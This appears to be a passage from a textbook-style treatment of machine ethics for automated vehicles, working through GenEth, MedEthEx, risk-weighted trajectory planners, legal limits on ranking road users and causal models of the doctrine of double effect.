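The hospital case adds two considerations, speed and harm to persons, so every tuple now has five numbers. The principle does not change, because the clause protecting autonomy already gives the right verdict.

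In the hay-bale case, sudden braking would make the vehicle behind hit the driver's car. The automated control takes over, presumably to hit the bale instead. The ethicists now need to separate bad collisions from worse ones and slight harm from serious harm, so they widen both scales to ±2. The existing principle would leave the driver to brake, because the reversed tuple, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the autonomy clause. GenEth adds a minimum for harm to that clause, then a new clause for collisions.

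| After | Change to the language | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | Adds collision, lane and autonomy, each −1 to 1 | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Weaving | None | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1 |
| Hospital | Adds speed and harm, each −1 to 1 | No change |
| Hay bale | Widens collision and harm to −2 to 2 | lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3), or collision ≥ 1 |

Unlike the Metric of Evil, GenEth can give evidence for its conclusions. When the car takes over from a weaving driver, it can cite the clause about lanes and the judged case behind that clause.

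### The four-case principle and the pedestrian

Anderson and Anderson do not report how the four-case principle handles the pedestrian, but one can calculate it from their numbers. Taking control, which has the tuple (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), does not pass. It fails the lane and collision clauses because 0 is less than 1, and the autonomy clause because −2 is less than −1.

Leaving the driver in control has the reversed tuple, (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). This meets all three minimums in the autonomy clause, because lane is 0 (minimum −1), autonomy is 2 (minimum −1) and harm is −2 (minimum −3). Under the principle, it is therefore preferable to leave an unresponsive driver in control while the car heads for a person. Everybody agrees that this is the wrong answer, even though the principle fits all of its judged cases.

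The fault comes from the minimum of −3 for harm. GenEth raised it only far enough to exclude the reversed hay-bale case, where the difference was −4. None of the first four cases showed that −2 was also too much.

Adding the pedestrian case fixes this. Working by hand from the four-case principle, one has to raise the autonomy clause's minimum for harm from −3 to −1, which excludes the reversed tuple. Taking control must still satisfy some clause, so one also adds "harm ≥ 1". The principle then gives the right verdict in all five cases. Neither change gives speed any weight, so the principle still leaves the reckless driver in control until somebody enters the speeding case too.

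The principle that Anderson and Anderson publish for all six cases has five clauses:

```
lane ≥ 1
or collision ≥ 1
or harm ≥ 1
or (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1)
or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1)
```

The principle returns the right verdict on all six. They acknowledge that it covers neither everything an assisted-driving system might do nor every interaction between its features. For example, suppose that the driver is not reacting to a person ahead, and the only way to avoid hitting the person is to swerve out of the lane. If lane, autonomy and harm each score ±1, taking control has the tuple (0, −2, −2, 0, 2) and meets the principle's condition on harm. Leaving the driver in control has (0, 2, 2, 0, −2) and meets the condition on lane. The principle therefore ranks leaving the lane and hitting the person equally. One more judged case would fix this as well, but someone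 would have to think of it first.

### Dependence on the encoding and the order of cases

GenEth might have judged the pedestrian case correctly after four cases. Taking control in the hay-bale case improves the collision score by 1 and the harm score by 4, so either could explain the verdict. The learner used the collision score. But a principle with "harm ≥ 1" in place of "collision ≥ 1", and a minimum of −1 for harm in the autonomy clause, fits the same four cases and favors taking control in the pedestrian case. Since both principles fit the judged cases, the search procedure determined which one GenEth learned.

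The encoding matters just as much. The published tuples score the harm to a driver struck from behind at ±2, but the harm to a pedestrian struck by a car at only ±1. They also record no difference in collisions for the pedestrian, perhaps because Anderson and Anderson take collisions to mean damage to vehicles. Other ethicists could reasonably choose other numbers. Here is what the four-case principle does with four encodings of the same event:

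| Encoding of the pedestrian case | Tuple for taking control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As published | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | Prefers leaving the driver in control |
| Harm scored ±2 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 4) | Does not rank the actions |
| Collision scored ±1 | (2, 0, −2, 0, 2) | Treats the actions as equal |
| Collision ±1 and harm ±2 | (2, 0, −2, 0, 4) | Prefers taking control |

The principle, the event and the ethicists' verdict are the same in every row. The ethicists therefore have to agree on both what a car should do and how to score it, and apply the scores consistently from case to case. It would help to define each score in writing before anyone enters a verdict.

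The order of the cases affects how soon errors disappear. If the pedestrian case comes first, the only features are autonomy and harm, and the learner has to set "harm ≥ −1". That principle already gives the right verdict on the hay bale. In the published order, the current principle at each step gets the weaving case wrong, the hospital case right and the hay bale wrong, and the principle learned from the first four cases gets both remaining cases wrong. One correct prediction in five is not a fair estimate of accuracy, because GenEth prompts for cases that contradict earlier ones or involve duties the principle does not yet use. The result still suggests that a builder should start with the clearest and most serious cases, and should not deploy a principle merely because it fits every case so far.

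### MedEthEx and its 18 cases

An earlier system, MedEthEx, used the same method on a dilemma with few enough cases to list them all. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) considered a patient who refuses a recommended treatment. The healthcare worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers chose three duties beforehand: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

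They trained the system on four of the 18:

- A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a medication that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, having heard false rumours about it. The worker should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The worker should try again.
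- A patient whose career and social life have suffered from a large facial growth refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression. The worker should try again.

The system learned from these cases to challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer any harm or lose a large benefit. This principle determines whether to challenge the decision in all 18 cases.

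The four training cases decide many others partly because the antibiotic case is so extreme. If a worker should respect a fully autonomous decision even when the patient will probably die, the same presumably holds when less is at stake, which settles the other eight cases with fully autonomous patients. The rest of the principle involves more guesswork. The cancer patient is the only training case that combines harm with a less than autonomous decision, and that patient also stands to lose some benefit, so no training case shows that harm alone would justify trying again. Anderson and colleagues say the learner left benefit out of that clause because their implementation favours clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. They take the result as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but some of that support comes from the software's bias towards short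 clauses. They drew the verdicts from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, and do not describe anyone else judging the other 14 cases.

MedEthEx also shows why the Andersons use clauses instead of the weighted sums in Sweeney's calculator. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The cancer case has the differences (2, 2, −2) in favour of trying again, so n + b must exceed a. The antibiotic case has (−4, −4, 3) in favour of accepting, so 3a must exceed 4n + 4b, and n + b must be less than ¾a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

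However, the two verdicts rule out a weighted sum only on the scale that the researchers chose. If respecting a fully autonomous decision scored much higher than +2, positive weights could fit all 18 cases.

### Hooker and Kim's objection to intuitions

Both systems take ethicists' verdicts as data. Ross thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are to ethics what observations are to science, and the Andersons adopt this view. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, agree with the Andersons that a machine needs explicit principles, but object to deriving them from intuitions. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that morally irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's intuitions. People want self-driving cars largely because humans make mistakes, so it would be odd to build human intuition into the cars.

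The Andersons could reply that they consult experts. Hooker and Kim answer that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's, but their evidence is indirect. As they concede in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions. The analogy with driving errors is also loose, since a driver has only a second to react, while an ethicist can deliberate for hours.

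GenEth has some protection against a stray intuition, because the ethicist has to reconsider any two verdicts that conflict on the same description. Anderson and colleagues compare this procedure to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts principles to fit judgements about cases, and judgements to fit principles, until they agree. But the check only detects inconsistency. If all the ethicists share a prejudice and apply it consistently, their verdicts won't conflict, and GenEth will turn the prejudice into a rule.

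Hooker and Kim give an example of a mistake that no consistency check would find, which is to treat notifying an overseer as a violation of the patient's autonomy. On their account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with a coherent plan of action, and telling the overseer does not stop the patient from doing anything. They compare two cases of pulling a pedestrian off the street. If no car is coming, this interferes with the pedestrian's plan to cross when the road is clear. If a car is coming that the pedestrian hasn't noticed, it doesn't interfere, because the plan never included stepping in front of a car.

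This matters for the driving cases, where taking control always counts as the same loss of autonomy for the driver. A driver who has not seen the person ahead presumably means to drive on only if the road is clear, so on Hooker and Kim's account taking over doesn't reduce the driver's autonomy. Scoring autonomy at 0 for both actions would stop the four-case principle from preferring the wrong action, but the two actions would then tie.

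Their other complaint about autonomy is less convincing. They imagine a company that could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. To prevent this, they say, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough with one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a weighted sum, but MedEthEx's clauses do not add duties together. Every clause requires an autonomy difference of at least −2, and overriding a fully autonomous decision has a difference of −3, so no benefit can justify it. The six-case driving principle lacks this safeguard, because a gain in lane-keeping is enough to override the driver. Whether a principle of this form protects autonomy depends on which cases the ethicists entered.

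A harder problem is what to do when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They expect agreement in the areas where such machines will be used, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. When the Andersons tested GenEth, a small group of ethicists mostly agreed with its verdicts. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. Each position seems right for some machines. A medication reminder can pass a disputed case to a nurse, but a car whose brakes have failed will hit somebody whether or not ethicists agree. GenEth can't provide a verdict in such a disputed case. At most, it can show whether the ethicists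 differ over the relevant features, their degrees or their relative importance.

Hooker and Kim propose to do without judged cases and test a machine's rules directly. Under one test, the reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. They apply it to an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. The rule passes when it is described that narrowly, because the situation is rare and the city would not crack down. But his real reason is probably that he needs to be on time and can get away with using the siren. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would monitor them and nobody would get away with it, so the rule fails. The result depends on how the driver's reasons are described, and Hooker and Kim accept that a human has to describe them. They avoid relying on intuitions about verdicts,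 but they still face a version of GenEth's encoding problem.

### More than two actions

Each of GenEth's cases compares two actions, but the Andersons want machines to use a principle to sort longer lists of actions. The robot they describe in Scientific American had only a few options, such as reminding a patient again or accepting a refusal. Sorting works only if the comparisons are transitive. If action A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Anderson and Anderson say a principle can define such a relation, but the six-case driving principle does not.

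Suppose nothing is wrong on the road and the car can leave the driver alone, sound a warning or take control. These actions score 1, 0 and −1 on autonomy and 0 on everything else. The principle allows a loss of one point of autonomy, so it ranks taking control equal to a warning, and a warning equal to leaving the driver alone. But it ranks leaving the driver alone above taking control, because taking control loses two points. A program that sorted the three actions might order them differently depending on which pair it compared first. A judged case in which leaving the driver alone is better than a needless warning would remove this particular fault by raising the minimum for autonomy to 0.

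The tuples also treat every outcome as known. In the hay-bale case, the system can supposedly determine that the vehicle behind will hit the car if the driver brakes. Anderson and Anderson call probability and time "meta-features", which affect the values of features without being features themselves, and leave them to other parts of the system.

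## Adding risk and many possible manoeuvres

On a real road, a car's software can only estimate what each manoeuvre will lead to. It also has far more than two manoeuvres to choose from, because the car can vary how hard it brakes and how far it steers. A builder therefore has to replace the model's pair of options with a continuous range, from which the software usually samples some candidate paths, and replace each option's single outcome with a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

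### Expected harm

*Expected harm* combines the chance of an injury with its severity. For one person, it is the probability *p* of a collision times the severity *H* of the injury, on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst possible). An option's total is the sum over everyone it affects:

E(option) = Σ pᵢ × Hᵢ

If outcomes are certain, every probability is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the same verdict on the pedestrian case as before, because braking scores 0 and continuing scores the pedestrian's full injury. It can also compare options that all carry some chance of injury, where a rule against needless harm gives no guidance.

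In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the road. The car can brake in its lane and risk being hit by the vehicle behind, or swerve towards a cyclist.

| Option | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0 | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.0280 | 0.0180 |
| Swerve | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.022 × 0.9 = 0.0198 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.0257 | 0.0198 |

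The rule of least total harm picks swerving, while the rule of least harm to the worst-off person picks braking. Both rules use the same numbers from the table and differ only on whether a benefit to some people can make up for a risk to another. Without the occupant, braking would have the lower total, 0.018 against 0.0207, so the cyclist bears the extra risk partly to spare the occupant a minor injury. If the builder had scored that injury at 0.05 instead of 0.1, braking would have the lower total even with the occupant included, 0.0230 against 0.0232. The severity scale is therefore also a moral choice, because it sets how many cases of whiplash count as much as one death.

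With a continuous range of manoeuvres, the car can also shift risk between people by small amounts. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger describes a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the truck raises the occupants'. The car's position in the lane therefore favours one party or the other, even though the car isn't choosing whom to hit.

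### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a model for cars that have run out of good options. Every road user has a moral *claim* on the car not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect that kind of person. A *moral profile* is the rule that combines claims and valences. The model works as follows:

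1. An ordinary planner drives the car until every available action would break at least one of three duties: not to endanger passengers, not to endanger others, and to obey traffic rules.
2. For each action, the program calculates the harm to each road user by multiplying the change in speed during the collision by a vulnerability factor.
3. It then averages over what the car might actually do. An action usually has a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of ending in each neighbouring position.
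4. The moral profile selects an action.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless the collision would be severe for the car's passengers. Under "threshold egoism", the car protects its passengers unless the collision would be severe for someone with a higher valence. A collision counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a threshold, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for a vehicle occupant in a frontal crash.

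In the worked example, the car carries a child and two adults. It can hit a wall, a child on foot, or another car head-on, and the child on foot has the highest valence.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At the higher speed, every collision is severe, so each profile gives up its first priority and the "altruistic" car runs over the child. Evans and colleagues call the work a "what if" study and do not prescribe these settings. But with any profile that reverses its priorities at a threshold, a small error in the estimated speed near that threshold can change who gets hit.

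By design, the model does not add up different people's claims. If one adds them anyway, using the published figures for the higher speed, the result depends on whether one counts vehicles or occupants. If each vehicle counts once, hitting the wall has the lowest total, at 14.21 against 16.71 for hitting the child. If each occupant counts separately, the total for hitting the wall rises to 39.49, and the total for hitting the child is 23.31. A builder who programs "least total harm" therefore has to add up harm by person, not by vehicle.

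### A planner that spreads risk

Evans and colleagues' model takes over only in dilemmas. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp's *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that applies moral principles all the time, choosing a new path ten times a second.

The planner first samples many paths. For each one, a neural network predicts where the other road users will be, which gives the collision probabilities. A formula fitted to American crash records estimates severity from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate settings for people inside and outside vehicles. Each person's risk is the highest value of probability times severity along the path.

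The planner then sorts the paths into levels. A path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* drops to a lower level, and the car uses it only if no higher level has a path left. Unlike a hard constraint, this limit never rules out every path. Among valid paths, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it considers only risk.

Four principles make up the cost of risk:

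- *Bayes*: the average risk across road users.
- *Equality*: the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *Maximin*: the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- *Responsibility*: a discount on the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The planner adds the first three, each with its own weight, and subtracts the fourth. In the invented example, swerving scores better under Bayes. Braking scores slightly better under Equality, with an average difference of 0.0120 against 0.0126 for swerving. The two tie under Maximin, because the worst possible injury is 0.9 either way. Maximin ignores probability, unlike the worst-off rule in the table.

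Geisslinger and colleagues give the responsibility term the same weight as the Bayes term so that the car never tries to raise a responsible person's risk, but their printed formula divides only the Bayes term by the number of road users. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, the Bayes term adds a third of a person's risk to the cost and the responsibility term subtracts half of it, so these two terms together reward the car for endangering that person. The missing division may be only a slip in the paper, but a builder who used the formula as printed would reproduce the error.

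Geisslinger and colleagues could not test this principle, because the traffic in their simulations follows fixed paths and does not react to the car. They tested the rest in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some deliberately dangerous. Geisslinger later compared several versions of the planner, also on 2,000 scenarios. The figures below are the total harm from all collisions, and the fourth column was calculated by subtraction.

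| Planner | Car's own occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The combined version weights Bayes at 0.53, equality at 0.12 and maximin at 0.35, based on an online survey of 247 people. Compared with the selfish planner, it more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the car's own occupants, but the differences between the two planners' results suggest that more of it went to other motorists, whose harm rose by 1.07, compared with 0.51 for the occupants.

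These figures seem to support counting other people's risk more strongly than they support combining principles. Bayes alone does almost as well as the combination for pedestrians and cyclists, and slightly better overall. Equality protects pedestrians and cyclists best but adds more than 5 points of harm to the car's occupants. This is a known hazard of aiming for equality, which can also be reached by making the safer people less safe. Maximin does badly for everyone, probably because it ignores probability and so steers away from terrible but unlikely accidents towards more likely ones. A few collisions could account for the smaller differences.

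The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect than the choice between Bayes and the combination. A limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the fixed traffic, because slowing down can cause a crash if nobody else reacts.

The limit also lets the model handle overtaking. In one simulation, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, because staying behind would have taken too long. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, the car stayed behind, although it had no rule about scooters or overtaking. This worked only if the planner looked two seconds ahead, because it could not assess the risk of overtaking properly with one second.

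### Duties as constraints and costs

The planner may accept a little more risk if doing so saves enough time, as long as the risk stays below the limit. In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control*, Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues (2017) treat duties that may be traded off in this way as costs, which the controller adds up and minimises. They treat the other duties as constraints, which every permitted path must satisfy.

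If the double yellow line is a constraint, the car has to wait behind the branch that blocks its lane. If crossing the line instead carries a penalty of 5 and each second of waiting carries a penalty of 1, the car drives round the branch whenever it expects to wait more than five seconds. Avoiding oncoming traffic remains a constraint, so no delay can justify a collision.

Risk makes the constraints harder to write. No path is certain to be free of collisions, so the builder has to choose a limit, such as an expected harm of 0.01 for any one person. In the invented example, that limit rules out both options. The builder can then penalise violations heavily instead of forbidding them, which turns the constraint back into a trade-off, or can restrict whom the limit covers. If it covers only people who did not create the danger, and the occupant's expected harm of 0.010 counts as meeting it,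 braking passes and swerving fails.

Gerdes now defends a view close to this last version. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes work with Ford that starts from the duty of care drivers owe one another under traffic law. If someone turns in front of the car, it must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them "without dragging anybody else into it". It may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if the other lane is empty, but it may not swerve into a driver who is obeying the law. Gerdes opposes comparing the likely injuries of different people, partly because nobody can predict the outcome of a particular impact.

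This rule gives a clear answer when one road user has caused the conflict. It helps less when the brakes fail and two people are lawfully crossing ahead, because no road user created the danger. The rule also still needs an estimate of risk, because almost any swerve has a small chance of involving a third person, and a car that never took that chance could not steer round anything on a busy road.

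### Risk from other people's point of view

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that some of the planner's principles are out of context and can oppose each other. The principles do conflict, as the invented example shows, but a weighted sum exists to settle such conflicts, and the harder problem is justifying the weights.

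Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own criticism that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car in another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room to pull in, while the other driver doesn't know what the car will do. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems wrong, since the planner's severity formula uses both vehicles' masses and treats pedestrians separately, but their point about the other driver's uncertainty holds.

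Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared minimising the car's own risk, minimising the risk as others would see it, and minimising the average of the two. Minimising the average did best overall. The car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than when it minimised only its own, and the risk for each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk did worst, because it put so much risk on the car.

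In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. They also combine the alarm a manoeuvre causes with the danger it creates, which might be better kept separate in a moral model. A driver who is alarmed by a safe manoeuvre has a reason to complain, but it differs from the complaint of a driver whom the car has nearly hit.

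Other recent work ranks people instead of averaging over them. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that reduces collision risk for road users in order of priority. If the pedestrian ranked highest in the invented example, such a planner would swerve no matter how likely it was to hit the cyclist.

### Personal traits that the law excludes

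Once a model ranks people, the builder has to decide what the ranking may depend on. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission only gave advice, but Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems set a similar, binding rule that a system may not weight people by their personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering human life.

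The valences in Evans and colleagues' example break this rule because they place the young above the old and both above other adults. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that ranks based on the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, might be acceptable. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender and distinguish only between protected and unprotected road users. This fits an EU expert group's recommendation that cars should help correct inequalities in vulnerability.

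Removing a forbidden trait can change verdicts in unexpected ways. Without age, the three people in Evans and colleagues' car outrank the two in the other car instead of ranking below them. At 15 m/s, threshold egoism then has to protect only the pedestrian, whose expected harm is the same whether the car hits the wall or the other car. If the profile breaks ties by minimising harm to its own passengers, as risk-averse altruism does, the car drives head-on into the other car instead of hitting the wall. A builder should therefore rerun every judged case after deleting a feature, just as after adding one.

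It is less clear whether a model may use age to estimate injury. Older people are more likely to die in a collision, so a severity formula without age underestimates their risk. Including age would make the estimate more accurate, but the car would then treat two pedestrians differently because one is old. The commission's wording seems to rule out this use of age as well, and leaving age out is safer for a builder.

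Some unfair distinctions remain legal because they do not concern personal traits. Goodall points out that a car minimising damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, so people who had taken precautions would bear more of the risk. Evans and colleagues note that choosing to hit the rider without a helmet would seem to punish riders for not wearing one.

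The German commission also said that human lives must not be counted against each other. Geisslinger reads this as allowing a car to minimise casualties if the programming reduces every individual's risk to the same extent, and he considers his planner compliant. His results make that doubtful, because every group benefited but not to the same extent. Compared with the planner that had no risk term, the combined version reduced harm by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, by about half for other motorists and by 23% for the car's occupants. Equal reductions would conflict with giving extra protection to the vulnerable.

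### Errors in the probabilities

All these designs depend on numbers that the car has to estimate. If every probability is wrong by the same factor, a ranking by expected harm doesn't change. Halving all the probabilities in the invented example gives 0.0140 for braking and 0.01285 for swerving, so swerving still has the lower total. But the same error can change which manoeuvres pass a fixed limit. With the correct probabilities, both manoeuvres exceed a maximum acceptable risk of 0.01 per person. After the halving, the highest individual risk is 0.0099, so both count as valid and the planner starts to weigh comfort and punctuality again.

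Uneven errors can reverse the ranking. The car in the example puts the chance of hitting the cyclist at 0.022. If the true figure is above about 0.0246, braking has the lower total. If it is below 0.020, swerving is better for the worst-off person. An error of roughly a tenth can therefore change the result under either rule, and any car is unlikely to estimate the chance of a rare collision that precisely.

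The Munich planner is known to misjudge risk unevenly, for several reasons. It assigns some probability to vehicles being in places where they cannot drive, so it underestimates the chance of collisions on the road. It accounts for uncertainty about where other people will move but not about whether the sensors have detected and located them correctly. If the sensors are worse at detecting some groups of people, the car will underestimate the risk to them and treat them worse, even if its model contains no personal traits.

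Rough estimates are good enough for some purposes. Even with these errors, the Bayes, combined and selfish planners in Geisslinger's simulations all caused little more than half the harm of the planner with no risk term. The estimates are much less reliable for deciding between two people whose risks are nearly equal, and those are the cases where the principles tend to disagree. A builder can find such cases by rerunning each scenario with every probability raised and lowered within its likely error. If the verdict changes, the model has no sound basis for preferring one person to the other, and the car needs a default, such as braking in its own lane.

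## Adding causes, intentions and sequences of actions

A planner that compares risks still describes each manoeuvre only by its possible outcomes. Two cases of brake failure show what this leaves out. In both, two people are in the road ahead, and the car can avoid them only by swerving onto a slip road where a bystander is standing. We again treat every outcome as certain, to keep risk out of the comparison.

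In the *side-effect case*, the slip road leads away from the main road. The car takes it, kills the bystander and never reaches the two people. In the *means case*, the slip road curves back and rejoins the main road just in front of them. The car takes it and hits the bystander, whose body stops it. If he weren't there, the car would follow the curve and kill the two people.

In both cases, swerving kills one person and going straight kills two. Swerving also redirects harm onto a bystander in both, so the *r* column from the first decision table is the same for each case. As with the original trolley cases, a model that stores only these facts cannot distinguish the two. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes them by its condition on means, but a program can apply that condition only if the model records what causes what.

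### Causal agency models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that records causes. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", represents a choice as a *causal agency model*, which contains:

- actions, with exactly one action per option
- consequences, each either true or false
- causal links, in the form of an equation for each consequence that gives the actions and other consequences it depends on
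- intentions, meaning what the agent wants to bring about by each action
- utilities, which are whole numbers for how good or bad each action and consequence is.

Let *s* mean that the car swerves, *b* that the bystander dies and *t* that the two people die. The two cases then differ in one equation:

```
Side-effect case        Means case
b := s                  b := s
t := not s              t := not b
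```

Let the deaths *b* and *t* count −1 and −2 if they happen, and +1 and +2 if they do not. When the car swerves, it intends the two people to survive.

HERA finds causes by changing one fact and recalculating. The bystander's death is a *but-for cause* of the two people's survival if both happen and the two would have died had he lived. In the side-effect case, setting *b* to false changes nothing for the two people, because the car still swerves. In the means case, setting *b* to false makes *t* true, so his death is a cause of their survival.

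Each principle is a formula that the program checks against the model. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another one *dominates* it, which means that the other has all its good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. HERA's version of double effect turns the condition on means into a ban on any consequence with negative utility that is a but-for cause of one with positive utility. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this pair of cases, but their definitions settle it:

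| Principle | Side-effect case: swerve | Side-effect case: go straight | Means case: swerve | Means case: go straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |

In both cases, swerving totals +1 and going straight totals −1, so the utilitarian principle requires swerving. Neither option dominates the other, because each kills someone who would survive under the other. Only the principle of double effect distinguishes between the cases.

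Lindner and colleagues model doing nothing as having no consequences of its own, so their table of results lists double effect as "not applicable" to it, although they write that the principle permits it. A car with failed brakes has to go somewhere, so its builder must decide whether double effect permits doing nothing. It is also unclear whether a car is doing nothing when its software is steering it straight ahead. If the modeller makes going straight an action, *g*, and writes `t := g` instead of `t := not s`, HERA no longer counts swerving as saving anyone, because cancelling the swerve without also adding *g* leaves the two people unharmed. Double effect then forbids swerving even in the side-effect case, because swerving causes only the bystander's death.

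The pedestrian case shows a fault in the Pareto principle. If the model includes only the pedestrian's death, braking dominates continuing. But if it also gives the passenger's delay any negative value, braking has a bad consequence that continuing lacks, so braking no longer dominates and the principle permits running the pedestrian over. Lindner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted in exactly the dilemmas that people found difficult. With the delay included, the two principles also conflict in the pedestrian case, which nobody finds difficult.

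A but-for test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same harm. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. He would have died anyway, so throwing him is not a but-for cause of his death, and double effect permits it. By the same reasoning, a car would be allowed to drive into a pedestrian whom another car is about to hit, as long as its goal is good, such as arriving on time. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist for such situations.

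Their models also have to be built by hand, and they contain no separate record of who is affected. HERA therefore cannot determine whether the person harmed also benefits, as when a passenger gets whiplash from the braking that saves her life.

### What counts as the means

In the means case, the equations make the two people's survival depend on the bystander's death. Strictly, it depends on the car hitting him, and the car would stop even if he lived. A careful modeller might therefore record the impact, *h*, separately from the death, *d*:

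```
h := s
d := h
t := not h
```

If the modeller gives −1 to the bystander's death and 0 to the impact, double effect permits swerving into him. Setting *d* (his death) to false still leaves the two people alive, so the death does not count as a cause of their survival. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Moving the negative value from the lights to the electricity they consumed was a sensible correction in Dennis and Fisher's smart home, but moving it from the impact to the death removes the bystander's protection.

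Giving the impact its own negative value restores the verdict, but the modeller must then also score the impacts on the two people ahead. Otherwise, with −1 for the bystander's impact and −1 for his death, swerving totals 0, and double effect forbids it even in the side-effect case.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a different test for whether a harm is a means to a benefit. They delete every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and check whether the benefit still follows. (Their printed formula keeps those statements and deletes the rest, but the accompanying text makes clear that they intended the reverse.) In the means case, without the bystander, the car follows the curve and kills the two people. The test therefore correctly classes the harm as a means, however finely the modeller divides the impact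 from the death.

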